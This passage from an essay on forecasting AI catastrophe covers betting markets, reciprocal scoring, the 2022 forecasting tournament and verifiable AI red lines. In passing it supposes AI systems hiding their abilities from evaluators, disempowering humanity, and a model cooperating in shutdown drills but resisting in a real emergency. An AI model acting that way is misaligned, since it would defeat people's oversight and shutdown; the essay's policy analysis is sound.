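Real exchanges usually make sellers put up money in advance. Selling a yes share at price $x$ then amounts to buying a "no" share for $1-x$ dollars, which pays $1 if humanity survives. The buyer has to wait for that dollar. If she could earn a real return of $r$ a year elsewhere, a no share that pays in $T$ years is worth buying only if

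$$(1-x)(1+r)^T < 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x > 1-(1+r)^{-T}.$$

Her belief about extinction doesn't appear in this formula, because her other investments would also be useless if everyone died. With a 3% return and three years to wait, she should buy "no" shares only if the "yes" price is above about 8.5 cents. With 74 years to wait, it would have to be above 89 cents. A "yes" price of 60 cents in a market that closes in 2100 could therefore last for decades, even if every trader thought extinction was nearly impossible, because betting against it would earn less than other investments.

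The market price can be far too low if sellers don't have to put up money, or far too high if they do. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* mentions both problems and adds that even traders on the winning side can get better returns elsewhere. Manifold has at times given traders interest-free loans, which reduces the cost of waiting but doesn't help anyone who bets on yes.

### When people survive but the payment doesn't work

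A market on disempowerment is different, because people may be alive to collect. The difficulty is what their winnings would be worth. Let $v$ be the value of a dollar to a trader after disempowerment, compared with its value otherwise. If she thinks disempowerment has probability $p$ and there is no interest to consider, she breaks even at a price of

$$x = \frac{pv}{pv + 1 - p}.$$

Suppose a contract pays a dollar if AI disempowers humanity, and a trader thinks the chance is 20%. If she expects a dollar to be worth the same either way, she breaks even at a price of 20 cents. If she expects it to be worth a quarter as much after disempowerment, because banks have stopped working or AI systems have bid up the price of food, she breaks even at about 6 cents. But a dollar could also matter more to people who had lost their jobs and could still buy what they needed. If it were worth three times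 as much, she would pay up to 43 cents. A price of 6 cents therefore doesn't show whether traders think disempowerment is unlikely or expect money to be worth much less afterwards.

After a point of no return, by contrast, shops and banks might work normally for years, and people may not agree that it has passed. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 40% chance that it will pass by some deadline. If it does, she thinks there is only a 20% chance that the judges will say so. If it doesn't, she thinks there is a 70% chance that they will agree it hasn't. If they make neither ruling, they cancel the market and return everyone's money. The chance of a yes is then 8% and the chance of a no is 42%, so the fair price of a contract that pays $1 on a yes is $0.08/(0.08+0.42)$, or 16 cents, even though she thinks the event is 40% likely.

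Money may also lose much of its value to one side of the market. Someone who mainly wants it to reduce AI risk would have little use for it once the risk could no longer be reduced, but a sceptic who wants a new car could still use it. The two could therefore want to trade even if they agreed about the probability.

### Paying the pessimist first

One way around the extinction problem is to pay the winnings in advance. The optimist gives the pessimist money now, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world survives.

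The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk who thinks AI will probably kill everyone. The terms appear in a post by Caplan, *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that isn't aligned hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030. The main rules are simple:

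- If biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, the world hasn't ended.
- If someone deliberately ends the world using an AI system under their control, Caplan wins, but not if someone merely builds an AI system and turns it loose.
- If it looks as though everyone is still alive, neither side can argue that this is a simulation or an AI's deception.
- Debts and winnings pass to heirs, though Yudkowsky's heir must pay only if he or she inherited more than $200 of value from him.

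The first rule makes the bet easy to settle, but it also means Yudkowsky has to pay if AI systems take over the world and leave people alive. A version of the bet that covered disempowerment would need the kind of judge the bettors avoided.

Without interest, both men break even if the chance of doom, $p$, is 50%. Caplan pays $100 and expects $200 \times (1-p)$ in return, so he gains if $p$ is lower and Yudkowsky gains if it is higher.

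Waiting changes this. Suppose each of them wants a return of $r$ a year for delaying his spending, apart from any risk that the world ends. The break-even probability after $T$ years is

$$p^* = 1-\frac{(1+r)^T}{2}.$$

The table gives this figure for the original bet, which lasts about 13 years, and for a second bet on the same terms. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe him $500 plus inflation in 2030. This second bet lasts a little under four years, rounded up to four in the table.

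| Real return wanted for waiting | Break-even in the 2017 bet | Break-even in the 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | about 0% | 38% |

Even these figures assume that the bettors would otherwise spend the money now. If they can save and borrow, their beliefs about doom may not matter. Suppose Caplan could earn 2% a year above inflation. His $100 would grow to $129 by 2030, but he could spend it only if the world survived, and in that case the bet pays $200. He should therefore prefer the bet unless he is certain of doom. If Yudkowsky had to pay 6% a year above inflation to borrow $100, he would owe about $213 in 2030 instead of $200, so he should prefer the bet even if he thought doom was impossible.

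Both men could therefore gain from the bet even if they agreed about AI. Caplan more or less says so when he describes it as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

A pessimist's total borrowing would be more revealing. Caplan says he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last few years, and he thinks they should if they are serious. This is a reasonable challenge to someone who is 99% sure of catastrophe, but it has less force against someone who is 50% sure, because she has an even chance of living with the debt for decades. Banks also limit how much people can borrow, and many pessimists would rather prevent the catastrophe than enjoy the time before it.

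### A bet of 10,000 euros

The post *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet of this kind that Colbourn had already made. In 2024 the other bettor, Vasco, gave €10,000 on Colbourn's behalf to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000 plus inflation to Vasco or a charity Vasco chooses.

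Colbourn calculated that €10,000 now was worth about the same as a 50% chance of losing €20,000 later. He also thought that PauseAI could do much more good with money in 2024 than at the end of 2027. Vasco thought the chance of extinction was about one in 10 million a year, so he hardly needed to consider it and mostly had to judge whether Colbourn would pay. He expected shares to earn 5% a year above inflation, or about 20% by the end of the bet. The bet would therefore be better for him than shares if he received at least 60% of the promised repayment, and he expected to receive 90%.

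Colbourn's terms amount to borrowing at about 21% a year above inflation. Several commenters told him to take out an ordinary loan instead. He replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was irregular, and that loans against his cryptocurrency charged about 10% interest, a rate that might rise. At a steady 10%, he would owe about €14,200. He accepted worse terms largely because a public bet would show he was serious. One critic thought this made such bets misleading, because people present them as statements of belief when they are partly a way to buy publicity. The bet got people to talk about the risk, but its odds don't reveal the probability either man had in mind.

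Repayment was hard to guarantee for larger bets. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000, but he had heard that a contract secured on his house might not be enforceable. An escrow account, in which a third party holds the money, would protect the optimist, but the pessimist would have to lock away $500,000 to receive $250,000. She would do better to spend the $500,000 directly. The bet appeals to her only if she can spend the money before the end, which conflicts with the optimist's need for her to keep enough to repay him.

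### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Another approach is to pay people now for predicting something that researchers can observe now, such as other people's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) call their version reciprocal scoring. In a simple form, it works like this:

1. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups and gives both the same question.
2. Each forecaster predicts the median answer of the other group.
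3. The organiser pays her according to how close she gets.

Members of the other group are trying to predict her group's forecasts in the same way. If everyone expects everyone else to look for the truth, each person does best by doing the same, because her own best estimate is a good guess at what other careful people will conclude.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. Forecasters randomly assigned to it were as accurate as those scored against the real outcomes with a proper scoring rule. Both groups beat a control group that didn't feel accountable to either measure. In a second study, highly accurate forecasters predicted one another's estimates of the effects of government policy, which nobody could check directly.

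The first result is encouraging, but the method's main weakness remains. If everyone expects the other group to say 0.5%, then 0.5% is the best answer even for someone who privately believes 10%, and even if the real risk is 30%. Any number can sustain itself this way if people expect it from one another. News and statistics draw people towards the truth on ordinary questions, but on extinction people may converge on whatever number seems respectable.

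### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used a safer version in its tournament from June to October 2022. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes its four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged the groups so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other. Finally, each merged group saw the forecasts and arguments of the others. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and typically spent dozens of hours on 59 questions.

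Participants could win prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030 once those dates had passed, and for explanations that helped others forecast better. For later dates, they gave their own forecasts and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Only their predictions about the two groups counted toward the reciprocal score. A worried participant could therefore record 10% as her own view and predict 0.5% for both groups without hurting her score. The drawback is that no prize rewarded the accuracy of her 10% forecast.

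Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says experts and superforecasters were supposed to combine their strengths and converge on good predictions, but mostly didn't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Dropouts may have contributed, since 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

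The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts also gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, compares the top fifth of each group by reciprocal score with the whole group. The figures are median forecasts for 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left.

| Group | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | AI causes extinction |
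|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top-scoring superforecasters | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Top-scoring AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

The top-scoring experts were closer to the superforecasters than to the other experts. But there were only five top-scoring experts and 16 top-scoring superforecasters, so a few people could have changed these medians considerably.

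### Why agreement is not accuracy

Who gave the low numbers is some reason to take them more seriously. Predicting other people's forecasts requires understanding their arguments, and Hadshar mentions evidence that people who do it well are also more accurate on short-run questions. It is unknown whether this holds for forecasts about 2100. The tournament's early results don't help much, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall.

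Predicting other people's forecasts is also a separate skill from predicting events. The superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores because they were better than the experts at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, but they were no better at predicting the experts' forecasts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so they may already know their friends' opinions.

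The worried participants seem to have made the opposite mistake. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong believers in AI risk expected other people's long-range forecasts to be higher than they were, perhaps because people tend to assume that others think as they do. The error might also reflect poor judgement in general, though someone can badly misjudge her colleagues' views and still be right about AI.

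An engineer who has worked with an unreleased model may have good reason to be more worried than outsiders. The 2021 version of reciprocal scoring would reward her for ignoring what she had seen, since the other group hasn't seen it. In the tournament, she could use this knowledge in her own forecast, but analysts who favored forecasters with high reciprocal scores would have no reason to give hers more weight.

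Shared errors are even harder to detect. In a public survey connected with the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. The effect was probably smaller for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested that. If the percentage format had raised every participant's answer tenfold, participants would still have predicted one another's answers very well, because they had all used the same format. Their reciprocal scores would not have revealed the error.

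The low estimates may still be right. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argues that this kind of research would be worth funding even if it brought only modest gains in information, and only for planning one to five years ahead. That claim is much easier to defend than one about extinction by 2100, because researchers can check short-range forecasts and find out whether forecasters with good reciprocal scores also make good predictions.

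### Rewarding private evidence

Peer prediction tries to reward people for revealing evidence that only they have. The organiser asks each person to report what they saw rather than make a forecast, works out what that implies about another person's report, and scores the implied prediction against the actual report.

Suppose two evaluators test the same AI system separately, and everyone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it is dangerous. A test gives the right result, "alarming" for a dangerous system and "calm" for a safe one, 80% of the time. If the first evaluator gets an alarming result, there is a 68% chance that the second does too ($0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$). If the first gets a calm result, that chance is 32%. The organiser enters 68% as the first evaluator's forecast if she reports an alarming result and 32% if she reports a calm one, then gives her a Brier score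 when the second report arrives.

If the first evaluator has seen an alarming result and the second evaluator is honest, the first gets an average score of 0.44 for telling the truth and 0.69 for lying, where lower is better. These scores can be calculated without ever finding out whether the system is dangerous.

But honesty is the best strategy only if the other evaluator is honest. If both always report "calm", they each score 0.20 without running a test. More elaborate versions use many questions and reward people only for agreeing more often than they would by chance, so always reporting "calm" earns no reward. Those versions would be hard to apply to a single point of no return. The organiser also has to know how often dangerous systems produce alarming results, which is a large part of what people disagree about.

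Self-resolving markets apply a similar idea to trading. In one design, people update a public forecast one after another, and the market has some chance of closing after each update. The organiser scores the earlier traders against the final forecast and pays the last few a flat fee. Since the last trader has seen everyone else's forecast and may know something new, an earlier trader's best guess at the final forecast should be her own honest estimate. The market can finish in a week, so nobody's money is locked up until 2100, and a bet on high risk can pay out before any catastrophe happens.

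This works best if later traders have new evidence. If they have only read the same articles as earlier traders, the final forecast may reflect little more than prevailing opinion, and traders who anticipate that opinion will be paid for matching it. Peer prediction and self-resolving markets therefore seem better suited to questions where several people hold separate evidence, such as whether a particular unreleased model can copy itself, than to the chance of extinction by 2100.

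## When a question that cannot be checked is worth asking

People who want a forecast about a milestone defined by danger often have to choose between the question they care about and one they can check. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock call this a trade-off between rigour and relevance. A question is rigorous if people can establish its answer objectively, and soon enough to score the forecasters, and relevant if its answer should affect what people do. Questions about human extinction are relevant but may take decades to settle, and by then it may be too late to act on the answers. Asking about next year instead gives a quick answer, but how much that answer has to do with extinction is often debatable.

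### A career plan built on the wrong date

Suppose a researcher is considering a training programme that would let her make a useful contribution to AI safety in six years. To keep things simple, suppose she is sure that AI will take over, and thinks this is equally likely at any time from year 5 to year 15. The chance that her training pays off before the takeover is

$$\frac{15-6}{10} = 90\%.$$

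But if Kokotajlo is right, her contribution has to come before the point of no return. If that comes four years before the takeover, it falls somewhere between year 1 and year 11, and the chance that her training pays off in time is only

$$\frac{11-6}{10} = 50\%.$$

This could change her decision. Suppose she could instead take a job now and contribute 60% as much value after one year, which would be early enough in either case, so the job is worth 0.6. The training is worth 0.9 if she goes by the takeover date, so she should train, but only 0.5 if she goes by the point of no return, so she should take the job.

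More accurate forecasts of the takeover date wouldn't help her with this. She needs to estimate the gap between the two dates, and probably nobody will ever be able to check her estimate. But a rough estimate is enough. Each year of gap lowers the training's chance of success by ten percentage points, so the job is the better choice if she expects a gap of more than three years. She can judge that from how quickly rival developers copy one another, or how long governments take to pass laws.

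### What people lose either way

Forecasters get no feedback on a question that never resolves, so they can't learn from their mistakes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock cite earlier research by Tetlock suggesting that forecasters who have to wait for feedback make bolder forecasts and rely more on their theories, especially if they tend to explain everything with one big idea. Karger and his coauthors also expect forecasters to feel less accountable if they won't find out for 10 or 20 years how well they did, and someone who forecasts the point of no return may never find out.

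Forecasters may mean different things by the same question. Two people who each give a 30% chance that "AI takes control" can seem to agree for years, until someone has to write resolution criteria and asks whether an elected government that always follows an AI system's advice is still in control. Without a result, nobody can tell which forecasters are good. Someone who says 1% and someone who says 50% can both keep their reputations, and the more confident or famous one may have more influence.

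If a question must be resolvable, its answer may also concern the wrong event. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Metaculus has a question on whether machines will reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040. At the time of the essay, more than 1,300 forecasters together gave this a 96% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defines parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they considered a watered-down definition. In their view, exam results don't even show whether AI will replace workers, let alone whether it will kill people.

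### Using both kinds of question

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend a portfolio that includes both questions that can be settled but have doubtful relevance and questions that are clearly relevant but hard to settle.

For the rigorous part, they propose groups of early-warning indicators, each of which should correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but only weakly with the others. For instance, experts in 2015 nominated three early signs of a future in which AI causes major upheaval in office work by about 2040.

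For the relevant part, they use reciprocal scoring, in which teams predict one another's forecasts. They suggest adding it to every question that will take years to settle, a practice they call shadowing, so that teams learn within days how accurate those predictions were. They expect predictions of other teams' forecasts to lose accuracy more slowly than forecasts of the events themselves as both reach further ahead, but they admit this is hypothetical.

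Another of their proposals tests forecasters' reasons as well as their probabilities. Two teams exchange explanations for their forecasts, and a team earns credit if its explanations make the other team more accurate. Suppose a forecaster moves from 30% to 50% after reading an explanation. If the event happens, her squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.25, and the team that persuaded her gains 0.24. If the event doesn't happen, her error rises from 0.09 to 0.25, and the team loses 0.16.

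Arguments that improve forecasts on questions we can check could provide some indirect evidence about questions that never resolve. Suppose one team argues that AI systems will increasingly hide their abilities from evaluators. If that argument keeps improving other people's forecasts about next year's safety tests, it deserves somewhat more weight in a forecast about disempowerment. Going from safety tests to disempowerment is still a big step, because the argument could be right about the tests and wrong about whether hidden abilities would let AI systems take over.

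### Why 2045 and 2450 were worth knowing

Uncheckable questions can also reveal disagreements that better-defined ones miss. Rosenberg and colleagues, for example, asked when AI will displace humans as the main force determining the future, an outcome each participant would judge alone. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never".

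The same survey had a much more precise question, about whether "powerful AI" would exist by 2100. It defined this as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of US economists. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%. Anyone who saw only those answers might think the two groups expected much the same future.

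The sceptics and the concerned participants seem to disagree mostly about what happens after powerful AI arrives. The sceptics argued that the few tasks AI still couldn't do might be very important, and that its physical abilities would lag behind its mental ones. They also thought people might not deploy powerful AI widely. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment, while the median concerned participant gave 4%.

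Some of the 405-year difference may come from the question's wording or the small sample. Several sceptics expected humans and AI to merge gradually, which doesn't fit the question very well. Each group had only 11 people, so one or two different answers could have moved a median a long way. But the groups also disagreed about the world, including robots and deployment, so at least part of the difference is probably real.

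The researchers also asked about extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being as a result of AI. The table gives the median chance of at least one of these outcomes in each period. These are separate medians, so the columns don't have to add up to 100%.

| Period | Concerned participants | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
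| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Nobody alive today will be able to score a forecast for the year 3023, and several participants stressed how little confidence they had in theirs. The table is still useful because it shows that the groups disagree less about whether AI will eventually do great harm than about when. A sceptic who gives this a 30% chance over a thousand years has reason to want research on controlling AI, though not necessarily to treat it as urgent.

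Questions that resolve by 2030 would have revealed little of this. The best of them should close only about 5% of the groups' gap on existential catastrophe, and the researchers did not measure how much any of them would change forecasts of the displacement date. But the uncheckable question suggests better checkable ones. For example, forecasters could predict how long companies will take to hand over a type of work once AI can do it, or how quickly robots will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the sceptics' long delay between powerful AI and displacement as a subject for further research.

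### The case against using these numbers in public policy

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using forecasts of existential risk, but not to the forecasts as research or to their use by companies and other private decision makers. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models openly, it should be able to explain to those companies where its estimate of the risk came from.

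They consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. But they think no past event is similar enough. The industrial revolution and the extinction of other animals, for instance, don't show how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Another way is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids. They have recorded thousands of small impacts and can estimate from those how often large ones happen, and they can use physics to work out how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. No comparable theory covers AI progress and the politics around it.

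That leaves forecasters' judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the participants' reasons were mostly ordinary speculation.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record doesn't justify trusting one forecaster over another on extinction risk, because accuracy on elections is little evidence of accuracy on extinction, and a record can't show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that she reports 1% whenever it is lower than that. The first forecaster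 would need something like a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring the second under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects each separately. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough with the logarithmic score. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. Large exaggerations are even easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, she has probably been too pessimistic, since the chance of that would be only $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, if she were right. So exaggeration is hard to detect, but not undetectable as they claim. Their point about elections is stronger, because those 300 events would have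 to come from subjects other than human extinction.

They also suspect that forecasts of AI risk are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge reasons why forecasts might be too low, but leave these aside because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict people's freedom.

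Even a well-founded number can mislead people. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. If experts' numbers start as vague fears and officials take only a vague impression from them, the numbers may add only an appearance of precision.

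### Replies

A reader of the essay replied that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. That is also a claim about existential risk, so it needs the kind of evidence they say nobody has. They want governments to choose policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader agreed, but asked why the policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high.

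A government may not need to know which forecast is right to decide on a policy. Suppose a policy would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, and is worth adopting if it lowers the risk by at least 0.01 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues' median sceptic, who put the risk at 0.12%, would expect a reduction of 0.012 points, and their median concerned participant, who put it at 20%, would expect 2 points. Both should support the policy. One of the sceptics similarly said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance. But if the policy were so expensive that it was only worth adopting for a reduction of at least 0.5 points, only the concerned participant should support it. Knowing which forecast is right therefore matters most for very costly measures such as halting AI development, which Narayanan and Kapoor most want to prevent.

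Another reader objected that policymakers need to know how much a particular measure would reduce the risk, which they can't learn from a single probability of doom. For an asteroid, people can estimate the risk with and without intervention and compare the two. There is no clear "without intervention" case for AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, as part of making a good product.

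Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already proposed something that partly deals with this. They would ask forecasters to suppose that a government adopts a policy immediately, with everything else the same, and to estimate

$$\Pr(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{no policy}) - \Pr(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{policy}).$$

The question compares the policy with the course the world is already on, so nobody has to imagine developers making no effort at safety. Using the difference in risk also keeps attention on the size of the benefit. Halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 reduces risk by a hundred times as much as halving a risk of 1 in 100,000. But this may be the hardest question of all to check, because the government will either adopt the policy or not, and nobody will see what would have happened otherwise.

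Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that a government shouldn't impose large burdens on people just because a group of forecasters puts a risk at 10%. Their argument is a weaker reason to leave AI development unrestricted, since that also exposes people to a risk they may not accept. They think forecasts can be useful to officials if the forecasters explain their evidence and methods. That seems a sensible minimum, because officials can assess the argument for a forecast even when they can't check the number.

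### Limits on risk and limits on capability

Rule makers face a similar choice between relevance and rigour. They could limit the risk itself, for instance by banning any model with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a thousand deaths. Or they could require safeguards once a model has a particular dangerous capability, as AI companies' capability thresholds do.

A limit on risk is closer to what people care about than a limit on capability. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk, which makes them a useful measure for regulation. When it was published, three leading companies already had policies with capability thresholds. The paper adds that regulators and companies can use a risk limit to help decide where to set a capability limit.

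A simple model shows how that could work. Suppose $a$ is the number of times a year that somebody tries to use a model for a deadly attack, $f$ is the chance that the safeguards fail, and $c$ is the chance that the model's help is good enough for the attack to succeed. For small risks, the yearly chance of disaster is about

$$a \times f \times c.$$

If there are two attempts a year and safeguards fail 5% of the time, $c$ must be below 1% to keep the risk below 1 in 1,000. Evaluators can then test for a 1% success rate on parts of the task, without estimating the overall risk each time.

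But the 1% threshold depends on the estimates of $a$ and $f$. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can remove the safeguards. The failure rate then rises from 5% to nearly 100%, which makes the risk about 20 times as high even though the model is no more capable. So somebody still has to answer the hard question about risk when setting a capability threshold, and should answer it again when circumstances change.

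Other industries have better ways to estimate such risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1975 study of nuclear reactors that broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller ones, gave each a probability, and combined the probabilities. This method works if engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail. Nobody has such a list for AI systems that can do many kinds of work in almost any setting. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act nevertheless calls on developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling methods. It does not define these methods, and Jackson and colleagues say there is no consensus on what they are. Two companies could therefore report very different risks for similar models and both claim to have followed the code.

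One approach they describe produces broad bands of risk instead of exact probabilities, and states the assumptions behind them. This would avoid some of the false precision that worries Narayanan and Kapoor. It would not help much when a model is near the edge of a band and a company is waiting to release a product.

### Why red lines have to be verifiable

Binding rules between countries need even more rigour. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Kokotajlo. A red line can prohibit a use, such as giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or a behaviour, such as uncontrolled hacking by AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. The campaign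 doesn't endorse any particular line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a London meeting in December 2025 where more than 140 people from government, industry, civil society and academia discussed related problems.

The idea comes partly from arms control. Treaties ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines on the grounds that some risks are intolerable and should not merely be managed. A country that keeps to a ban while its rival secretly breaks it may end up weaker and no safer. If neither can check on the other, both have a reason to cheat, even if both would prefer that nobody did.

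Unreliable checks can also produce mostly false accusations. Suppose 5% of large AI projects violate a treaty, and inspectors catch 90% of the violators but also wrongly accuse 10% of the other projects. They would correctly accuse 4.5% of all projects and wrongly accuse 9.5%, so about two thirds of the accusations would be false. Governments would soon stop taking them seriously. If the inspectors wrongly accused only 1% of innocent projects, more than four fifths of the accusations would be true.

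Some proposed red lines would be very hard to check as written. *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance* describes a proposal to prohibit AI systems that "cannot be immediately terminated if meaningful human control over them is lost". Inspectors could test this literally only by losing control of a system and then trying to turn it off. A more practical rule might require developers to shut down every copy of a model within an hour during surprise drills. Inspectors could check that, but a system might cooperate in drills and resist in a real emergency, so the rule would address the original concern less directly. The article also reports that the proposal's supporters want any treaty to include auditable verification, which suggests that they would have to accept some compromise like this.

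Even a clearly worded question can be hard to check. It's clear what it would mean for an AI system to have authority over nuclear weapons, but countries keep their command systems secret, and few would let a rival's inspectors examine them.

### Who has to accept the answer

How much rigour a question needs depends largely on who has to accept the answer. The researcher choosing between training and a job only has to convince herself, and most of the consequences would fall on her if she is wrong. She should ask about her own point of no return, even though nobody will ever settle it, because relying on the takeover date could lead her to the wrong choice. Writing down why she expects a gap longer or shorter than three years would help her revisit the decision if her reasons turn out to be wrong.

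An AI company planning its own research is in a similar position, and by Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, it can use whatever forecasts it finds helpful. But when the company decides whether to release a dangerous model, other people bear much of the risk, so they have good reason to ask for more than the private judgement of its staff.

Researchers can ask vague questions as long as they follow up on the answers. The dates 2045 and 2450 are not very informative by themselves, but they led Rosenberg and colleagues to ask the sceptics what they expected to happen after powerful AI. Researchers could now turn the sceptics' answers, such as those about robots and deployment, into questions that resolve within a few years. They should keep asking the vague question, because the checkable ones might all resolve without bringing the two groups' dates any closer together.

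A binding rule has to apply to people who think the danger is imaginary, so it should depend on something they would agree had happened, such as a model passing a named test or a developer failing a shutdown drill. Lawmakers still have to judge how closely that event relates to the danger, and they should explain their judgement publicly and review it as AI changes. They can't avoid this by writing the danger itself into the law, because a law that took effect at the point of no return would be too late to help, even if everyone could see when that point was reached.
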